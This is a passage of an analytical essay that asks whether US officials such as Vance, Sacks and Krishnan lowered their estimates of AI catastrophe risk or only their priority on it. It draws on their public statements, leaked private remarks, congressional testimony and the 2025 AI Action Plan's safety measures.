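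Vance's later statements can be compared with what he said as a senator in July 2024, shortly before Trump chose him as his running mate. At a Senate hearing on privacy and AI, according to VentureBeat, he said that chief executives of companies with "already advantageous positions in AI" often came to talk about "terrible safety dangers" and to demand quick regulation. He worried that rules made under that pressure would help the same companies.

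AI Safety Newsletter's *Implications of a Trump Administration for AI Policy* summarized Vance as accusing large technology companies of overstating the risks to justify rules that would stifle competition. In the milder remark that VentureBeat quoted, Vance questioned why the executives were speaking and who would benefit. That doesn't imply the risks are overstated, because a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger.

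Seven months later, at the Paris summit, Vance made nearly the same argument about incumbents. His economic aims had not changed much either. Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, wrote in a 2024 campaign profile that Vance wanted above all to make the United States strong, mainly by rebuilding its industry. The profile quoted Vance blaming Europe's weakness on deindustrialization. In Paris he said that too many of America's friends were deindustrializing.

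So the Paris speech is weak evidence that Vance had changed his mind. He was suspicious of safety warnings and in favor of industrial growth before he had any power over AI policy. If his public remarks shifted at all between July 2024 and May 2025, they shifted toward more concern, because the fears about cybersecurity came last. He may only have been adapting to his listeners, as the manifesto researchers would suspect. He had reason to sound confident at a summit of governments considering regulation and troubled in a conversation in Rome about faith. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* had already noted the mixture in 2024, when the political analyst Jon Lieber summed up Vance's views by asking what you get "when you cross a tech bro with a luddite."

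### Sacks and the failure of rapid takeoff

Sacks took a position on the risk itself. On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong," as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. ("Doomer" is a dismissive name for someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe.) Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprinted the whole post.

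Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In this scenario, the leading model uses its intelligence to improve itself, leaves every rival behind and soon becomes a godlike superintelligence. Sacks thought three developments contradicted this prediction. The leading models had similar scores on standard tests. Companies kept overtaking each other, which he said should be impossible once one of them achieved takeoff. And models were becoming specialized in areas such as coding or mathematics, so no single model was becoming all-knowing.

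He gave another reason later in the post, writing that AI models were "still at zero in terms of setting their own objective function," meaning that they did not choose their own goals. People had to give them context, prompt them heavily and check the results. This reason is more relevant to loss of control than the state of competition is, although a system could also cause harm while pursuing a goal someone gave it.

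These are claims about likelihood, backed by reasons, as the lowered-estimate account predicts. They could also be proved wrong. If one company pulled far ahead, or if models began to pursue aims of their own, Sacks would have to find other grounds for optimism or become more worried.

His evidence, however, supports less than his opening line claims, because it concerns only one route to catastrophe, in which a single system gets far ahead of all its competitors. Equally capable models from five companies could each help a terrorist design a virus. Competitors can also improve quickly together without any of them taking a decisive lead. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* replied that progress was still rapid. METR, a nonprofit, measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, and GPT-5 fitted METR's existing exponential trend. But the article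 also cautioned that METR's own new research suggested the measure might not reflect practical usefulness, because AI agents often wrote working code that nobody could use without further changes.

An invented example shows the limits of the argument about competition. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, made up of 1.2% for a runaway system and 0.8% for misuse. After reading Sacks's post, the official cuts the first figure to 0.2%, so the total falls to 1%. If the loss is $50 trillion, as in the earlier example, that cut is enough to make the official drop the $60 billion testing rule. But a rule that removes 10% of the misuse risk is still worth $40 billion, so Sacks's evidence would give the official no reason to drop it.

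Sacks qualified his optimism too. "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change," he wrote, and he ended by saying there was no guarantee that the situation would last. The change he described there was that a few companies might come to dominate the market after the investment boom ends. He didn't discuss what would happen if takeoff was only delayed.

In much of the rest of the post, Sacks explained why he considered the current market "Goldilocks." He wrote that five American companies were competing hard, that open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost, that startups could build specialized products, and that predictions of mass unemployment looked overblown. Fortune (2025) covered the post largely as an economic forecast and placed Sacks near the middle of the argument between Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several of Sacks's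 points are reasons to like the industry's structure, but they provide little evidence about how dangerous its products are.

Sacks did take seriously the danger that corporate and state power would combine, with officials and companies turning safety rules into censorship. He called this the "most likely dystopian outcome" and compared it to what he thought the Twitter Files (internal documents about how Twitter moderated posts) had exposed. He also warned that a market with one winner was more likely to produce "Orwellian outcomes." On this view, a safety agency can itself cause harm, which adds to c, the cost of a safeguard. Sacks therefore has a reason to oppose some safety rules that doesn't depend on how likely a mass-casualty disaster is.

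Sacks wrote the post on 9 August, more than six months after Trump revoked Biden's AI order and 17 days after the White House published the AI Action Plan. His conclusions about the latest models therefore could not have caused either decision. He may have expected the same thing all along and found GPT-5 a good occasion to say so, in which case his estimate of the risk was already low and had not fallen.

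Showing that Sacks had stopped believing in the danger would require a statement from before 2025 in which he treated it as serious. The post doesn't contain one, because he attributed the failed predictions to other people. His early support for Trump doesn't show that he once believed in the danger either. Third Way, a think tank, recorded that in May 2024 Sacks preferred Trump's views on cryptocurrency to Biden's and endorsed Trump two months later.

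### Krishnan on how soon AGI might come

In the weeks after GPT-5's release, Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser on AI, made a similar claim. He wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Zvi, 2025, *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*).

Krishnan made three claims in that sentence. "Proven wrong" concerns timing, so it supports the lowered-estimate account. "Distraction" concerns priorities, and "harmful" concerns consequences. The word "now" suggests that Krishnan thought recent evidence had settled the matter, but it doesn't show that Krishnan had previously expected AGI soon.

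The strength of his claim depends on what he meant by "imminent." Zvi thought the statement reasonable if it meant within six months or perhaps a year, because GPT-5 gave some indication of what OpenAI had ready. He thought it plainly wrong if it meant within several years, since one company's modest release is weak evidence of what will follow. On 31 August, Jack Clark of Anthropic was still predicting that someone could build very powerful AI by the end of 2026. Zvi thought that forecast too aggressive but did not think it could be ruled out.

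A later date doesn't necessarily make a danger much smaller. Zvi also quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who argued that a median forecast of 15 years until AGI, instead of 6, should make little difference to what people do now. Greenblatt thinks the chance of very rapid change, such as AI fully automating AI research within three years, matters more. An official who cares mainly about the current presidential term might disagree, because moving AGI from 2028 to 2032 would put most of the danger in someone else's term. The official would have changed their estimate of the date, but the effect on policy would come from how little weight they gave to later years.

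Officials may also not have believed what they said. Zvi hoped that Krishnan was "engaging in rhetoric" and did not believe what he had written, because Zvi found it hard to see how someone so well informed could be mistaken. That is poor evidence that Krishnan was insincere. But officials who want to build data centers quickly have a reason to describe AGI as distant whatever they think, so even a clear estimate is weaker evidence of their views than it seems.

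Zvi, citing Krishnan and Sacks, wrote that the dismissal of near-term AGI seemed to be "an official White House position." Vance had said in May that AI might destroy cybersecurity very soon. Cybersecurity could fail without AGI, but his remark is inconsistent with a belief that AI's serious effects were decades away.

### Attacks on the people who warn

By November 2025 Sacks was claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with about $1 billion (Fortune, 2025). He blamed wealthy supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on AI risk. He named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

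This claim is about motives and money, so it can affect a risk estimate only by removing a reason for worry, and it can't show that AI is safe. Suppose a listener thinks that experts would warn the public with 80% probability if AI were dangerous and 20% if it were not. Hearing a warning then multiplies the odds of danger by four. If the listener decides that donors would have paid for the same warnings in either case, both probabilities become 80% and the warning is no longer evidence. The listener should then return to whatever estimate the other evidence supported, which might be high or low.

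Vance's suspicion of large companies works the same way. He thought incumbents were exaggerating danger to shut out competitors, while Sacks blamed philanthropists. Brundage had answered Vance's argument in February, pointing out that people outside the large companies were also warning of serious near-term risks, and that company leaders kept raising the alarm even though they had little to gain from it under the new administration. He also cited an international scientific report that he thought industry had not captured.

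In January 2026 Sacks warned that pessimism could cause America to lose the AI race, and Fortune (2026) reported that he equated calls for better safety measures with willfully abandoning that race. Pessimism could have that effect even if the fears behind it were correct, so the warning doesn't add anything to the case he had made in August about takeoff.

### How the officials differed

The statements below are sorted by what they assert. "Lowers" means the official argued for a low estimate or a low priority, whether or not they had once held a higher one.

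| Statement | What the official asserted | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vance, Paris, February 2025 | Opportunity should get the focus, and regulation could kill the industry. | Lowers the priority |
| Vance to Douthat, May 2025, on security | AI could soon end cybersecurity. | Raises the estimate for cyberattack |
| Vance to Douthat, May 2025, on a pause | China might carry on and dominate America. | Neither lowers the estimate nor settles the priority; questions the safeguard |
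| Sacks, August 2025, on takeoff | No model is escaping its competitors, and models don't set their own goals. | Lowers the estimate for loss of control |
| Sacks, August 2025, on censorship | Governments and companies may use safety rules to control speech. | Lowers the priority, by making safeguards look harmful |
| Krishnan, after GPT-5 | AGI is not imminent. | Lowers the estimate, by moving the danger further off |
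| Sacks, November 2025 | Rich donors manufactured the fear. | Neither |
| Trump, December 2025 order | Biden's policy was an attempt to paralyze the industry. | Lowers the priority |
| Sacks, January 2026 | Pessimism could lose the race. | Lowers the priority |

The lowered-priority account fits Vance's statements best, although his priorities looked much the same in 2024. Sacks's and Krishnan's statements are closer to the lowered-estimate account, but they show only that the two were optimistic in August 2025, not that their optimism was new. Sacks also made arguments about the cost of precautions, which are compatible with a low estimate of the risk because an official who thinks a danger is small has good reason to object to that cost.

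One official's reasons also may not be another's. Rubio and Kratsios signed the AI Action Plan along with Sacks, but people can sign the same plan for different reasons, and their signatures don't show that they thought competition between AI companies had disproved rapid takeoff. Trump's remark about paralysis was about the effect of Biden's rules on business, and a president with almost any view of the danger could have made it.

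Vance and Sacks seem to have differed most on loss of control. Asked in May about AI that was getting out of control, Vance treated a pause as a hard problem because of China. Sacks wrote in August that models had no ability to set their own goals, which suggests that he thought loss of control was unlikely with models like those available at the time. Evidence that models had begun to resist their operators would therefore challenge Sacks's view directly, but it would give Vance less reason to change his unless it came with some assurance about what China would do.

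## Did officials say anything different in Congress or in private?

Vance sounded confident about AI before world leaders in Paris and troubled about it in an interview three months later. An official whose tone changes that much in public might say something different again in private. The lowered-priority account predicts a difference between public and private statements, because officials who still feared a catastrophe but put growth first would have reason to hide some of their fear from voters and investors. Under the lowered-estimate account, officials would have little fear to hide.

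Some leaked private remarks express alarm, especially Vance's. But they date from 2026 and concern cyberattacks, and Vance had described much the same fear in public a year earlier. Testimony to Congress is even less informative, because officials can discuss AI policy at a hearing without saying how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### Why the audience matters

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it, and the listener can't check it. An official's remark that the risk from AI is small fits this description well.

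Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a listener can learn from such talk. In their model, a sender who knows something sends a message about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action that affects them both. When the two want somewhat different things, the receiver learns only a range in which the truth lies, such as "low" or "high." Under some further assumptions, the receiver can expect to do better the closer their interests are.

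Suppose the chance of catastrophe is between 0% and 10%, and the public thinks every value in that range is equally likely. An official knows the true figure but wants people to react as if it were one percentage point lower, perhaps to sustain investment. If people believed exact figures, an official who knew the risk was 5% would say 4%. People would learn to add a point, so the official would say 3%, and soon people could no longer learn anything about the risk from the official's figures.

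Two vague messages can still be credible. The official says "low" if the risk is below 7% and "high" if it is above. People who hear "low" assume 3.5%, the middle of that range, and people who hear "high" assume 8.5%. An official who knows the risk is 9% wants people to believe 8%, so the honest answer, "high," brings them closer to that than "low" does. At exactly 7%, the official wants people to believe 6%, which is 2.5 points from both 3.5% and 8.5%, so neither message is better.

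If the official wanted to shift people's reaction by only half a point, three believable messages would be possible. At 2.5 points or more, the official would say "low" whatever the truth was, and nobody would learn anything. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that a sender and receiver who want exactly the same thing can communicate the whole truth, and that messages between people with directly opposed interests are no more useful than babbling.

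What officials say about risk depends on what they want from the listener. An official who wants investors to fund data centers has a reason to understate the risk when speaking to them, but may have a reason to overstate it to AI executives whose help the government needs against hackers. Even in private, officials may want to influence the people in the room.

Officials may also hide their views to avoid disapproval from the people around them, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, in which a private preference is what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures" and falsification means choosing a public preference that differs from it. Kuran's related idea of knowledge falsification fits risk estimates better. It means misrepresenting what one knows, usually to make a false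 preference more convincing. An adviser who doubts the 2025 policy might say "I support it" and then add "the danger is overblown" to sound sincere.

People who hide their views often do so because everyone else seems to disagree with them, so many can suddenly start speaking openly once a few do. Something like this may have happened in spring 2026. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, told the Washington Post that top cabinet officials were now "saying the words 'safety' and 'AI' in the same sentence," which they had not done a few months before. The Jerusalem Post repeated the remark and said such talk had been taboo in the administration.

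But officials would also suddenly start talking about safety if they had just learned something frightening, and Anthropic had recently shown them Mythos. Private remarks from 2025 would help distinguish these explanations, because officials who had been hiding their concern would already have been worried then.

### How closely private words match public ones

Most politicians leave little record of what they say in private, but John F. Kennedy taped conversations in the White House. In 2009 the political scientist Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private statements to see whether they revealed the same beliefs.

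Renshon used the operational code, a measure of how a leader sees politics. Dyson and Parent (2017), in *The operational code approach to profiling political leaders*, explain how researchers score it. They take sentences in which someone acts on someone else, note whether the speaker or another party is acting, and rate the verb from −3 for punishment to +3 for reward. Vladimir Putin's sentence "We are using force against the bandits, not the people" gets −3, with Putin's own side as the actor. Researchers use thousands of these scores to assess whether a leader sees the world as hostile, prefers conflict or cooperation, and feels in control of events.

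Renshon found that Kennedy's public and private statements revealed broadly similar beliefs. The match may be weaker in an emergency, since research on the Cuban missile crisis found signs that Kennedy was at first belligerent in private.

Saddam Hussein was a harder test, because people often assume that dictators lie in public. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American forces found thousands of recordings of his private meetings. Researchers compared 58,000 words from these meetings with 330,000 words of his speeches and interviews. In 13 of 16 comparisons, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. The main difference was that he spoke in more definite terms in public and gave more complicated opinions in private.

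These results make it less likely that American officials invented their public views on AI. But the operational code measures a general outlook, and two people with identical scores could put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and 10%. The difference in Saddam's case is also the kind that would matter most here. Sacks wrote publicly that doomer narratives were wrong. If he privately thought they were probably wrong but might be right in five years, his outlook would be consistent, but his risk estimate would be noticeably higher than his post suggested.

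Private statements can also be more precise than public ones. Azusa Katagiri and Eric Min found this by analyzing more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, comparing public and private statements with the White House's judgments of Soviet resolve. They also found that Soviet actions influenced American leaders more than Soviet statements did. These findings are a reason to look for officials' private remarks about AI, but to give more weight to what officials did about the danger.

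### Testimony to Congress

Dyson and Parent observe that foreign leaders don't answer questions under oath about their beliefs. Congress can question American officials under oath, and knowingly lying to it is a crime. This gives officials a reason to tell the truth about facts, but prosecutors would find it very hard to prove that an official who estimated a risk at 1% really believed it was 10%.

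Kratsios testified about the AI Action Plan before a Senate Commerce subcommittee on 10 September 2025. His prepared statement, *AI've Got a Plan* (Kratsios, 2025), called the plan a "giant leap" that built on Trump's first steps toward American AI dominance in 2018. *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios Testifies* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he joined the first Trump administration in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer, so he had been part of that earlier effort. His enthusiasm for dominance can therefore be explained without assuming he changed his mind in 2025.

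A prepared statement is also a poor guide to its speaker's own estimate. Under Circular A-19, a long-standing White House budget office rule, agencies submit draft testimony for clearance before sending it to Congress. Budget office staff show the draft to other interested agencies, settle disagreements and check it against the president's program. Kratsios could have delivered the same statement about dominance whether he put the chance of catastrophe near zero or at 5%, because reviewers would have had good reason to remove a 5% estimate from his draft.

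Live answers are harder to control than prepared statements. Schafer and Crichlow (2000), in *Bill Clinton's operational code*, compared Clinton's prepared speeches with his spontaneous remarks and concluded that the spontaneous ones were the better measure, particularly of his personal leanings. By the same reasoning, Kratsios's answer to an unexpected question would be more useful than his opening statement. The official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2025), also contains his written answers to five senators, but staff usually help draft such answers and have time to check them against policy.

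Legislators don't often need an official's estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe for their work. Before Kratsios appeared at a House Science subcommittee on 14 January 2026, the House Science Committee published a briefing paper, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), with five main questions for the hearing, none of them about the likelihood of a catastrophe. The questions covered the plan's most important recommendations, the obstacles to carrying them out, how Congress could help, what further laws it should pass and how Kratsios's office was coordinating with other agencies.

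Scientific American reported that Democrats at the hearing pressed Kratsios on budget cuts to science agencies and on the administration's attempt to limit state AI laws. In the transcript published by Tech Policy Press, Representative Zoe Lofgren objected to federal payments to Elon Musk and accused his chatbot Grok of giving people access to child pornography. Kratsios could have spoken frankly on all these subjects without revealing whether he thought AI might kill millions of people. His prepared statement that day, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), again began with the plan and its strategy.

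Lutnick's confirmation hearing in January 2025 took place just after DeepSeek's success had shaken the stock market. Arguing on grounds of competition rather than danger, he complained that the Chinese company had relied on American technology and promised to be tough on export controls.

His instructions to CAISI that June are a little more informative. According to the House committee's summary, he told it to evaluate national security risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, which fits the narrowed-risk account. But "such as" allows for other risks, and several people usually work on an agency's instructions too.

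Intelligence agencies give Congress their own view each year in the Annual Threat Assessment. In the March 2025 edition, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also expected the Chinese military to use language models for deception and fake news. An official who accepted these judgments would have more reason to fear falling behind, which raises the cost of a safeguard (c) in the simple model. But they would not learn from the assessment how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Career analysts write the assessment, so Sacks or Vance may have believed something quite different.

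### The April 2026 call

The best-known evidence of what officials said in private is a telephone call between Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the heads of the largest AI companies. The two officials asked about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks, a week before Anthropic gave a limited group of companies access to Mythos. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Satya Nadella of Microsoft joined the call, along with the heads of two cybersecurity companies. CNBC broke the story on 10 April 2026, and Varghese (2026) summarized it for Reuters in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release*.

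Two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously because the matter was confidential said the group also discussed what to do if AI models developed in attackers' favor, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. An Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment on the call but confirmed a meeting with senior officials and said the company had briefed the government on what Mythos could do in attack and defense. Anthropic therefore confirmed on the record that officials had heard about the danger, but not how they reacted.

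In May, the Wall Street Journal published a fuller account, *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026). It reported that Vance was alarmed and, according to people familiar with the matter, warned of cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to handle. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also took part.

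Vance mostly asks questions in CNBC's account of the call and gives a warning in the Journal's. Both accounts could be accurate, since he could have done both during a long call, but someone who read only CNBC's would know just that he was interested in the subject.

Other outlets repeated the evidence, which made it look stronger than it was. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* cited "multiple media reports" but quoted the same sentence as the Journal. TheWrap also placed the call in the week Bloomberg reported that unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor, whereas CNBC placed it before the release. Either one date is wrong or there was more than one call.

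More importantly, the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Journal's story said Vance was alarmed after the call with the executives, which suggests that they frightened him. The Journal reported that he was alarmed during the call and that an earlier White House briefing had contributed to his concern. If Vance learned of the danger from a government briefing, he had less reason to suspect a company of exaggerating it for its own benefit, as he had suspected large AI companies of doing in 2024.

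In every account of the call, Vance took AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously. He seems to have been concerned about more than stolen money, since failures at hospitals and water plants could kill people. In the quotes, he doesn't give a probability or mention loss of control. Because the call was about hacking, his not mentioning loss of control is weak evidence that he dismissed it.

### Was Vance more worried in private?

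Vance's private warning on the April 2026 call sounded very different from his Paris speech, but he had already expressed the same basic fear in public. He told Douthat in a published interview in May 2025 that he feared cybersecurity might soon collapse, though he was more specific about hospitals and water plants on the call. He had also said publicly in 2025 that AI would probably both help and hurt people. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that Amodei quoted that remark in a conciliatory statement that October and said it perfectly captured Anthropic's view.

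Vance's Paris speech differs more from his other statements than his public statements differ from his private ones. Preference falsification poorly explains why he didn't mention danger in Paris, since he was willing to discuss it with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat three months later. Cheap talk explains it better, because in Paris he wanted to discourage foreign governments from regulating American companies, and he didn't have that aim with Douthat.

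His colleagues' public remarks in the weeks around the call varied a good deal. Sacks, who had often accused Anthropic of scaring people for its own advantage, said in April that the cyber danger was "more on the real side," Fortune (2026) reported. On his podcast, he said that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat" and that he didn't think it was one, "as long as everyone does what they're supposed to do," by which he meant using AI tools to strengthen their defenses.

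Because of that last condition, Sacks's remark is compatible with real concern about what would happen if companies and agencies did nothing. Similarly, someone who thinks a flood is unlikely because the town will finish the levee would raise that estimate if the work stopped. Sacks's remark still points to a lower risk estimate than Vance's warning does.

Kevin Hassett, who directed the White House National Economic Council, went further in public than Vance reportedly did in private. He compared the review officials were considering for advanced models to the Food and Drug Administration's approval process for medicines. Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, wrote on X that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy" to deploy powerful technologies safely.

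Officials disagreed in private too. The Journal's sources said that some in the administration feared the response to Mythos was an overreaction. Public statements covered roughly the same range of opinion, from Hassett's comparison with drug approval to Sacks's reassurance, so this evidence doesn't suggest that the administration was uniformly calm in public and frightened in private.

### What leaks leave out

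Reporters hear about only some private conversations, and alarm makes a better story than calm. Suppose officials discuss AI risk in 100 private conversations and sound alarmed in 20, and reporters learn of half the alarmed conversations but only 5% of the relaxed ones. Reporters would hear about 10 alarmed conversations and 4 relaxed ones, so 71% of the conversations they heard about would be alarmed, compared with 20% of all the conversations. Outsiders don't know the real rates, so it is hard for them to correct for this.

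The people who leak also have their own aims. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June 2026, Bessent and Cairncross were at odds over the government's response to AI. Cairncross reportedly thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together. If the reported split was real, Bessent's side had a reason to tell journalists that the threat was serious and that he had acted quickly.

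Even someone who wanted less regulation might leak that Vance was alarmed, hoping that supporters of the hands-off policy would complain. The call also included executives whose companies sell cyber defenses, or whose models seem more impressive if the vice president fears them. The Journal did not say which of these groups its sources came from, so readers can't tell which way the account might be biased.

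Some anonymous statements are hardly private. When Bessent and Wiles met Amodei in April, a source familiar with Bessent's thinking told Axios that Bessent understood Anthropic was a private company but saw "a role for government to play here." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) doesn't identify the source, but aides often speak anonymously to get their boss's message out without an official quotation. Such a remark may be accurate, but it has the same weakness as a press release because someone chose it for publication.

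Vance also had a reason to sound serious on the call, because he wanted rival companies to cooperate with the government and with each other. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, which is somewhat better evidence of what officials believed. The meeting took time and risked alarming the markets, so they would have been less likely to call it if they thought the danger was imaginary.

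The timing is a bigger problem for explaining the policy of 2025. Vance's concern grew after a briefing on a model that did not exist when Trump revoked Biden's AI order. An official who had thought the risk negligible in 2025 could have sounded just as alarmed after that briefing as one who had worried all along, so the likelihood ratio may be close to 1. Vance's 2025 interview with Douthat is better evidence of his views that year.

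In August 2026, more than 1,300 AI workers were calling for the US to slow development. People inside the administration answered "What about China?", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), because they feared losing a lead they put at roughly six months. Vance had given Douthat essentially the same answer in May 2025. Officials are more likely to believe an argument they make so consistently to different audiences, but this one doesn't reveal how dangerous they think AI is.

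### Former officials, legislators and surveys

Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, and they may remember what colleagues said before Mythos. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the AI Action Plan, is an obvious person to ask. He worked in the White House science office from April to August 2025 and could describe discussions about the plan. But he was not there in January, when Trump revoked Biden's order, and his impressions of what Sacks or Kratsios believed would be secondhand. He also has some reason to present the motives behind his own plan as sensible.

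In 2025 ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, published an account of its private briefings with more than 70 British legislators. It reported that few of them were up to date on AI and its risks. Their views don't reveal what American officials thought, but the account suggests that some politicians have no settled estimate of the risk to hide. Someone who has never thought about loss of control may ignore it without having judged it unlikely or unimportant.

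An anonymous survey would avoid some of the problems with leaks, and researchers can use a list experiment for people who don't trust promises of anonymity. They give half the respondents three statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "Advanced AI could kill millions of people within 20 years." Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so no one reveals their answer to the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 1.4 statements on average and the second with 1.7, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

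This method works best with hundreds of respondents, so it would suit congressional staff or the civil service. The group behind the 2025 policy is so small that chance differences between the two halves would obscure the result. An average would also hide disagreement between people like Vance and Sacks.

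## What do the safety measures kept in the AI Action Plan show?

The AI Action Plan, which Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio signed in July 2025, warned that powerful AI systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and recommended that the government test for those dangers. So these officials still took misuse seriously, at least in writing. But they asked little of AI companies. Most of the safety measures they kept had uses besides preventing a catastrophe, and none dealt directly with loss of control.

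The plan that Dean Ball drafted is 28 pages long and contains more than 90 policy actions, according to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*. Rubio's signature on a document that long is weak evidence of what he thought about any one sentence, and he may not have had an opinion about most of its research programs.

The plan is a list of recommendations to federal agencies, not a law or an order, and officials attached no budget or deadline to its safety measures. Trump signed three executive orders to accompany the plan, on permits for data centers, exports of American AI and ideological bias in the models the government buys. He did not sign one on tests for dangerous abilities, though he had already ordered new rules on DNA screening in May.

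The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out three principles in its introduction. American workers should benefit from AI, AI should be free of ideological bias, and the government must stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology while also monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI." That last phrase could include loss of control or almost any other risk.

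### What officials recommended, and who has to act

The measures most relevant to catastrophic risk are in four of the plan's 30 sections. The table is based on AGORA's archived text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Section | What officials recommended | Who has to act | Does it bind anyone outside government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security risks in frontier models | Test models for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Check foreign models for backdoors. Hire leading AI researchers. | CAISI, with security agencies | No. Developers take part as partners. |
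| Biosecurity | Make research institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and enforce this. Help suppliers share data about suspicious customers. | Agencies that fund research, and the White House science office | Yes, once agencies write the rules, but only institutions that take federal research money. |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Start a research program, give the subject priority in the national research plan and hold a hackathon. | The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | No |
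| Incident response | Add AI to the standards and playbooks that response teams use. Encourage people to share information about AI vulnerabilities. | Cybersecurity, defense and standards agencies | No |

Officials came closest to giving a risk estimate in the section on frontier models, where they wrote that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future." The word "may" is tentative, but "in the near future" conflicts with any version of the lowered-estimate account in which officials had come to think all the serious dangers were far off. Krishnan's dismissal of imminent AGI a few weeks later is compatible with this warning, because a model doesn't need general intelligence to help someone make a weapon.

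The AI Action Plan supports testing American models because their risks are expected to preview what foreign adversaries will soon have. That is an odd reason to give if the main worry was the American models themselves, since it would make the tests useful as intelligence about rivals even if nobody feared an American model.

The plan's incident-response section covers accidents, or what happens "if systems fail." Officials wanted agencies to limit the damage to critical services and federal security officers to consult CAISI when something went wrong. Developers don't have to report incidents to the government. An official could support all of this as ordinary preparation, like a hospital's plan for power cuts, without expecting AI to kill millions of people.

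The AI Action Plan's section on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood," which can make a system's behavior hard to predict. Sacks signed the plan 17 days before he wrote that doomer narratives were wrong. Someone could believe both, but a person who thinks experts can't reliably predict a model's behavior has less reason to be confident about what the next model won't do.

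However, the benefit officials expected from this research was that the military and other security agencies could use AI more. They noted that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake, and that breakthroughs would let the country use AI systems "to their fullest potential" in national security. Someone with no fear of catastrophe could accept this argument for safety research.

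The biosecurity section is the only one in which officials asked for mandatory measures. They wanted DNA screening to be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation," so a supplier's own word would no longer be enough. They also stated directly that AI could create new ways for malicious actors to make harmful pathogens.

### What officials removed or discouraged

Officials did not bring back Biden's requirement that developers share safety test results. They wrote that his order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime." The word "foreshadowed" suggests they objected less to the reporting itself, which was fairly cheap for a large company, than to the rules they thought would follow. In the simple model, those expected rules are part of c, the cost of the safeguard.

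Officials also discouraged states from passing "burdensome" AI regulations. Agencies with discretionary AI funding were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if its rules might make the money less effective. The Federal Communications Commission was to look into whether state AI laws interfered with its work. But officials also wrote that the federal government should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws" that don't unduly restrict innovation. They didn't define "prudent" or "burdensome," so a state that wanted to require companies to test whether their models could help someone make bioweapons could not tell from the plan whether it would lose funding.

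The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, was to review investigations begun under Biden to see whether they burdened AI too heavily. Officials also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks. They did not ask it to remove the material on safety, which fits the idea that many of them disliked the social agenda they associated with Biden's policy more than they disliked testing for dangerous failures.

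Officials' support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with serious worry about misuse. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Officials praised these models for helping startups and for their "geostrategic value," and left the decision to release them with the developer. They did not recommend that CAISI test powerful models before their weights became public. An official who was very worried about engineered viruses might have wanted at least that, unless they thought a delay would let Chinese open models take over the market.

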